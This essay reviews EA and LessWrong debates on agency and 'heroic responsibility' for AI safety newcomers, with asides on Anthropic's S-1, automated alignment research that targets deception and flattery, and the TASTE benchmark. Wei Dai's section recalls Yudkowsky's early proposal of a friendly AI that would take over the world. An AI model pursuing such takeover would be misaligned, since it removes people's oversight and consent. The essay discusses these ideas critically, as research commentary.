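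Anthropic is less willing to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. In Darley and Latané's experiment, it would have been enough for one student to walk down the corridor, but a general slowdown needs nearly every leading developer to act at once, and a company that slows down alone may just fall behind. People inside the industry also feared the danger. 金融界 reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that the technology might be advancing faster than people could control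 it.

Only governments could make all the companies act together, and so far they have mostly issued declarations. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories had promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but had set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, though he has no power to impose one.

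### AI systems as safety researchers

Wasil didn't consider that some of the help might come from AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues described AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small, openly available models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

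The researchers had chosen failures they could measure, so an agent could try something, look at the score and try again. Deciding which research is worth doing gives no such feedback. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed AI models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. That is about 55 of the 92 pairs, which random guessing would match or beat roughly one time in 25. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

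If these results hold up, AI agents will take over the well-defined experiments that beginners often start with, and human judgement about what to attempt will become more valuable. Organisations were already short of people with that judgement.

### Invisible successes and distant fire crews

Two LessWrong posts from 2026 draw opposite lessons from the fact that nobody seems to be acting. Bogoed argued that successful prevention is invisible. Before 2000, programmers repaired a lot of software that stored years as two digits and would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Countries also agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Neither disaster arrived, and some people now say that neither problem was real. On this view, an observer may see no rescue because people have already prevented the danger.

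A reader asked how anyone could know what the Y2K repairs had achieved. If a few unrepaired systems had failed badly in January 2000, those failures would show what repairs had prevented elsewhere. Since there were no such failures, the repairs might have been largely wasted. Bogoed conceded that calling a problem overblown is different from calling it imaginary, and suggested estimating the danger from similar accidents, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed computers around the world in 2024. Another reader said engineers could test for the date bug more simply, by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program break. Alignment has no comparable test, so a year without an AI catastrophe may mean that safety teams are succeeding, or that AI systems aren't yet capable enough for their failures to be catastrophic.

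Ihor Kendiukhov took the other side, writing that his most costly delusion was thinking he could leave some problems to more competent people. Such people exist, he wrote, but there are too few of them for the number and severity of the problems. He had stuck to tasks that matched his experience because he assumed that more urgent fields were already full. An amateur would be a fool to run into a burning house if professionals were two or three minutes away. But if the nearest crew was three hours away and consisted of drunk, unfit amateurs, Kendiukhov thought that inexperience was no longer an excuse for staying out and had to be overcome.

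One commenter accepted that the calculation changes, but denied that it makes running in unequipped the best choice. A distant crew doesn't improve the amateur's chance of getting anyone out, and it makes him more likely to die with the people inside. The commenter thought the town's real problem was its fire service, and that working on that would do more good, though it would look less heroic.

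Kendiukhov is right about r, the chance that the crew would have saved the person inside anyway, and the commenter is right about p, your own chance of saving them. If the two are independent, your expected contribution is p(1 − r). Moving the crew from nearby (say r = 0.9) to three hours away (r = 0.1) multiplies that contribution by nine. With no equipment and a p of 2%, though, it only rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, which is far too little to justify going in at a 30% risk of dying. With proper equipment and training, p might be 60%, and the contribution would rise from 6% to 54%.

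Kendiukhov said that people should acquire the skills they lack. He expected this to be easier than it looks, because so few people are available that the standard for being useful is low, and because AI can now do much of the routine thinking and engineering. But the fellowships' rejection rates suggest that the standard isn't low for beginners in AI safety research, and applicants are competing with people who have the same AI tools.

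## Advice on agency and heroic responsibility, 2022 to 2026

*Lifeguards* was one of several posts in 2022 that urged people in EA to be bolder. The EA Forum's *Ambition* page lists it with two posts by Evie Cottrell, who was then leaving school in Britain. The first recommended boldness, and the second, about three months later, described its negative effects on her.

### Agency and its side effects

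Eight days after Wasil's post, Evie Cottrell's *Seven ways to become unstoppably agentic* (2022) defined agency as "the ability to get what you want across different contexts". By this she meant setting ambitious goals and achieving them, which she thought people could learn to do. She advised readers to ask for help, get used to rejection, make lucky meetings more likely, write to strangers, act without waiting for an institution's permission, ask basic questions and consider options that seem out of reach.

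Cottrell credited the last idea to another of Wasil's posts, and he wanted the same thing from Alice. When Cottrell was sixteen, her school gave pupils time off for work experience. She asked herself what the most ambitious placement would be, wrote to dozens of strangers and ended up at the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. She also recorded every rejection and suggested competing with a friend to collect the most, because someone who is never rejected probably isn't aiming high enough.

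Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on the post, expected the advice to excite the people who needed it least and put off those who needed it most. He was also uneasy about the suggestion that the things you need are always someone else's to give. Requests take little effort to make and can take a lot to answer. Suppose 2,000 newcomers share 50 senior people. If each newcomer makes five requests a year, a senior person receives about four a week. If each makes fifty, a senior person receives nearly forty a week, and most will go unanswered. One commenter proposed choosing a rate that would still work if everybody adopted it, and guessed that this would be a few requests a year to senior strangers.

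In September Cottrell published *Agency needs nuance*. She still thought most people ask for too little help, but she now distinguished getting things done from "social agency", Cotton-Barratt's term for a readiness to make bold requests and use one's connections. She thought her first post had encouraged too much social agency. People in EA had also begun to reward whatever looked like agency, so someone whose best plan was to study quietly in her room might organise events and write blog posts instead.

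Cottrell's examples were mostly her own mistakes. She had assumed that anyone who didn't want to help her would say no, then learned that some people find it hard to refuse. At a summer camp on rationality, people had shouted "AGENCY!" whenever someone did something unconventional. She later used the memory to silence doubts about whether she was imposing on others. One of the camp's staff replied that the camp had gone "a little too hard on agency" that year.

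Cottrell had also stayed away from school for three weeks before a university entrance exam. Her mother told the school she was ill, but the teachers suspected she wasn't. Cottrell thought the time at home had improved her chances in the exam and still endorsed her decision, but she had lost trust that had taken years to build. A reader replied that she had been right to ignore a pointless rule, since her absence harmed nobody. She agreed that it harmed nobody but still considered the lost trust a major drawback.

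Later advice still included the claim that people can learn agency. In *How to be more agentic*, Cate Hall (2024) described deliberately increasing her own agency to keep up with smarter friends. According to a summary by the EA Forum Team, she also warned that burnout destroys agency. So by 2024 at least some advice on agency included the concern for the rescuer that one reader had found missing from *Lifeguards*.

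Cottrell's second thoughts were about manners and wasted effort. She did not object to Yudkowsky's heroic responsibility, which she listed among the useful habits that networking can't replace.

### The car dealership

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, noticed in 2025 that LessWrong had no post explaining heroic responsibility to newcomers, although its users referred to the idea all the time. That November he published one, "Heroic Responsibility", which is about a car dealership.

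Suppose you own a car dealership that has sold a car with a faulty part. Sales passes the complaint to legal, which passes it to the garage. The garage can't find a replacement part and returns the complaint to legal, which tries finance, which sends it back to the garage. No department has taken responsibility for the problem, so as the owner you have to. You can delegate it, but you have to make sure somebody takes it.

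Next you hire Bob to run your advertisements, and some days he doesn't run any. This problem does have an owner, but he isn't solving it. Your business loses money whether or not that is Bob's fault, so you get Bob to do the work or find someone who will.

Then suppose you had hired an advertising agency instead of Bob, and its departments pass your complaint around just as your own departments did. You have much less control over another company's staff, but you still have to work out whom to persuade, because otherwise the advertisements won't run.

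Wentworth's rule is that if nobody else is going to solve a problem, solving it is your job, even if it is officially someone else's. Bob and the agency are like the lifeguards in Wasil's post who don't move, and Wentworth gives more practical advice than Wasil on what to do about them. You can find out why they have stopped and get them moving, find a replacement, or solve the problem yourself.

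Several readers objected that an owner who looks after her own business isn't being heroic. She bears the loss if the advertisements don't run, and she can fire Bob. A bystander at a pond has neither her incentive nor her authority. One reader thought a better example would be an intern in the legal department who sees the complaint being passed around, goes to each department head and insists that they decide who will deal with it.

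The same reader described E. D. Morel, a shipping company clerk in the 1890s who noticed that ships were taking guns and manacles to the Congo and bringing back rubber. He worked out that people there were being robbed at gunpoint, and campaigned to stop it. Wentworth replied that he had wanted to explain the concept first, and that its value to people who aren't in charge needed a separate argument.

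Anyone making that argument would have to account for how managers react. One commenter said that many managers dislike employees who take over things the managers want to control, and don't notice or reward the work when it succeeds. Some may obstruct it, because anyone who investigates a broken process may uncover corruption. Unlike an owner, an intern can't ignore these reactions, because she can lose her job.

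### Which problems are yours?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, asked what Wentworth's rule could mean when countless problems will remain unsolved. Taken literally, it makes all of them his job, which is absurd. If it only means choosing the problem where his time would do the most good, he couldn't see how it differed from ordinary EA advice.

One reader answered that heroic responsibility covers every part of the problems you take on, but doesn't require you to take on every problem. Another said that nobody assigns it to you and that you decide to accept it. If you decline, the problem may go unsolved, but you haven't failed at anything.

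The voluntary reading makes the rule coherent but much weaker. Harry tells Hermione that there are no excuses, but on this reading she has a good one if she never took the problem on. The rule then describes how to behave after you have chosen a problem. It doesn't settle whether Alice should choose alignment, which was the decision Wasil wanted her to consider. For that she still needs some estimate of what she could contribute and what would happen without her.

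Another commenter distinguished believing that everything is your fault from acting as if it were. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit or blame by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the group could assemble. If five people hear a man having a seizure and any one of them could fetch help, only the first to join the group adds anything. Each person comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets 20% of the credit if help arrives and 20% of the blame if it doesn't. Harry's rule would give each of them 100%, for a total of 500%.

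The commenter thought that sincerely believing the larger figure was self-deception, but that acting on it could still help a group coordinate. Whether you should get up, though, depends on what the others do rather than on either figure. You can stay where you are if someone has already gone for help, but if no one else will, you should go, even though your share of the blame for staying would be only a fifth.

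One reader called the notion of heroic responsibility "immensely toxic" in his friendship with a woman who had made credible threats of suicide and told him that it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He got out only by deciding that her life was her own responsibility and that he had already helped plenty. He didn't think that staying had helped her. He didn't know whether he would have left sooner if he had never heard of the idea, but it wouldn't have surprised him.

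Someone asked whether the responsibility is still heroic when another person forces it on you. A reply quoted Harry's speech and pointed out that, by its logic, your friend's pressure is just another excuse. Another reader said there were things she was unwilling to do to save someone who was threatening suicide and blaming her, and that she was content to care about herself in that way. If heroic responsibility is voluntary, her answer is complete, but someone in the middle of such a friendship is more likely to remember Harry's version.

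### Founders who save the world

Wei Dai made his more serious criticism in a separate LessWrong discussion. In 2012 a reader had worried about people with destructive values, and Dai extended this worry to people with biased beliefs. He thought that heroic responsibility, or a similar idea people had reached without reading Yudkowsky, was contributing to the race between AI companies to build superintelligence.

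Each company thinks, or at least says, that it is trying to save the world, and none has the public's consent. Wei Dai added that, by the same reasoning, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would seem justified in fighting the board that tried to fire him in 2023 if he believed it was interfering with his mission.

The claim about company leaders' motives is conjecture, and so are the replies to it. One defender of heroic responsibility thought Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted global influence, which isn't the same as taking responsibility for the world. Another doubted that the heads of the big AI companies would recognise themselves in Yudkowsky's idea, and noted that founders often fight boards that try to remove them. Money and rivalry could explain most of the same behaviour.

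Wei Dai argues that people are bad at overcoming their own biases, so societies use boards, judges, informed consent and the separation of powers to limit the damage that a confident but mistaken person can do. These checks rely partly on social pressure, and a community that admires people for doing whatever the job requires will find it awkward to criticise someone who has just overridden a board. The argument doesn't depend on what any executive was thinking.

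The first defender replied that seeking power and taking responsibility look different over time. People who have taken responsibility for a problem keep working on it after most others would give up, and turn down money and status that don't interest them, while people who want power move to whatever issue is fashionable and work with whoever has the most power.

The defender also thought that responsible people tend to accept power with narrow uses. A Soviet officer watching for missile attacks controls one important thing, whereas a billion dollars can buy almost anything and attracts people who want some of it. These signs may help in judging someone's life afterward, but many take years to appear, and a board has to decide whether to trust a founder long before that.

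Wei Dai pointed to Yudkowsky, who invented the idea of heroic responsibility and was also the original proponent of building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. Wei Dai asked how later readers would avoid misapplying the idea if its inventor had not. A defender of the idea answered that building AI was not an obvious route to wealth or prestige when Yudkowsky took it up.

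Other readers thought Wei Dai was attacking a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky has written a great deal about keeping to moral rules even when the stakes are enormous, and these readers took heroic responsibility to mean an obligation to succeed within those rules. This is a fair account of Yudkowsky's views as a whole. But in the widely quoted speech, Harry mentions no such limits and dismisses following the school rules as an excuse, so someone who knows only the speech would not learn of the limits.

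Wei Dai answered that predictable misuse counts against spreading an idea, even if the idea is sound when people understand it properly. He compared it to building a nominally aligned AI system that people will foreseeably misuse. One commenter suggested adding a rule against doing things that some notable group would consider very harmful, much like the usual precautions against the unilateralist's curse. Wei Dai thought this might be too risky, because nobody had tried it and the existing checks would weaken in the meantime.

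His advice would do more good if the idea changes what people do than if it only changes how they describe it. If the founders would have raced anyway, describing their choices in less flattering terms might expose them to more criticism but wouldn't stop them. OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and might have lost even if everyone involved had been taught to respect boards.

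In *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a LessWrong user called Dumbledore's Army argued that Martin Luther King took heroic responsibility by leading a national movement, and so did Osama bin Laden by leading a global jihad, since each could have decided it wasn't his job. Dumbledore's Army therefore advised people to ask whether a goal is right before cheering on the person who pursues it. This is good advice for spectators but less of a safeguard for the person acting, since bin Laden presumably thought his goal was right.

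### One per cent each

EA Forum user kuhanj worried that people in EA felt too little responsibility. In a 2025 talk to organisers of university EA groups, posted as "Taking ethics seriously, and enjoying the process", kuhanj quoted Harry's speech and said the world would be much better if people in EA took it to heart.

The speaker thought the movement worried too much about making mistakes and too little about missing opportunities. This might be partly because of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Its founder, a major EA donor, was later found guilty of fraud. The speaker condemned FTX's conduct but missed its ambition and urgency. The talk also set limits that Harry's speech lacks, including non-violence. Its second half recommended meditation and generosity as better motives than guilt. The speaker's own guilt had once been so severe that they felt comparable to a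 serial killer.

The main critic was Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. In a comment collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he often takes on heroic responsibility himself but doesn't want to encourage it, because its track record seems bad even excluding FTX. A hundred people can solve a whole problem if each solves 1% of it, but they solve only 1% in total if each attempts the whole problem and manages 0.01%.

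He also thought the attitude leads people to cut corners that matter, undervalue management and maintenance, and leave useful jobs that won't solve everything. It can also make them accept long shots by telling themselves that even a 1% chance would be worth it, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%. Shah granted that someone with good enough judgement would make none of these mistakes, but he didn't think most people's judgement was that good.

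Shah's percentages are only an illustration, and they assume that the problem divides into separately useful pieces. In a footnote to the 2026 post *Path to victory*, a co-leader of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship borrows a distinction between walls, which get a little better with every block, and bridges, which work only when complete.

Suppose a bridge has 100 parts and each person independently finishes their own part 99% of the time. The chance that all the parts get finished is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Somebody has to look for the missing part, much as Wentworth's owner does. But a few people can do that, and it will be easier if the others are working on their own parts.

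The speaker replied that people who take too little responsibility probably do much more harm than people who take too much. The harm from taking too little is less visible because it comes from inaction, such as billionaires not doing more about poverty, or societies neglecting factory farming and AI risk. The speaker had also never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it wouldn't solve everything.

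Shah answered that he was happy for the wider world to think more like people in EA, but that his advice was for people already in EA. The speaker called this a fair point, but suspected that most people who consider themselves part of EA don't give much weight to impact when choosing jobs or donating. The speaker agreed that going overboard could be a problem for those who do. By the end they disagreed mainly about how many people in EA need each kind of advice.

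Both sides relied mostly on anecdote and general impressions. Shah listed mistakes without naming who made them. The speaker had cited Harriet Tubman, who repeatedly went back to the American South to lead enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews from the Nazis. These examples show that extraordinary responsibility can do enormous good, but there is no matching list of people who felt just as responsible and achieved nothing. To find out which error is more common, someone would have to follow people who took the advice and similar people who didn't, and neither Shah nor the speaker had such a comparison.

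Even the favourite examples are hard to classify. One commenter cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, as a hero who wasn't reckless. The speaker disagreed, because Petrov had acted quickly, under great uncertainty and against the views of people around him. The speaker grouped him with Vasili Arkhipov, who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine in 1962. By the usual account, Arkhipov's refusal mattered because the launch needed the agreement of three officers. He was brave, but his case also supports the kind of check that Wei Dai wanted to protect.

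### Dividing the work

A group can take responsibility for a problem without asking every member to feel responsible for all of it. In *Three intuitions about effective altruism* (2022), a blog post published two months before *Lifeguards*, the writer thought EA had come closer than almost any other group to being "the adults in the room" during the covid pandemic, but added that this didn't require each person to feel responsible for the world.

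Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, the nurse who had doubted in 2014 that heroic responsibility would work on a hospital ward, made a related argument in a later essay, "The Importance of Sidekicks". She granted that there might be too few heroes trying to save the world, but was sure there were too few capable people helping them.

In *Path to victory*, the Sydney organiser tried to turn this into a strategy for AI safety, arguing that very few people can take heroic responsibility for the whole problem and that everyone else should pick one thing they can do well. The organiser admitted to having sometimes wrongly believed they were one of the few. They wanted more people who run training programmes to hope that some graduates would take on the larger role, but were wary of programmes devoted to that role, which might push people into lifting "a boulder heavier than they can carry".

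This is kinder to newcomers than Harry's rule and more specific than Wasil's advice. It also depends on the few knowing what everyone else is doing. The organiser saw that a field can fail because people wrongly believe somebody is covering a gap, which is the danger in Wasil's story. The proposed remedy was for organisations to be open about their possible blind spots, for example by admitting that they may rely too heavily on credentials when choosing applicants.

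The organiser also published some ChatGPT-generated criticisms of the plan. One was that openness won't be enough because organisations gain by appearing to have things under control, so independent reviewers should check whether anyone is really doing the work. The objection the organiser found most convincing was that this would have been a great plan in 2022.
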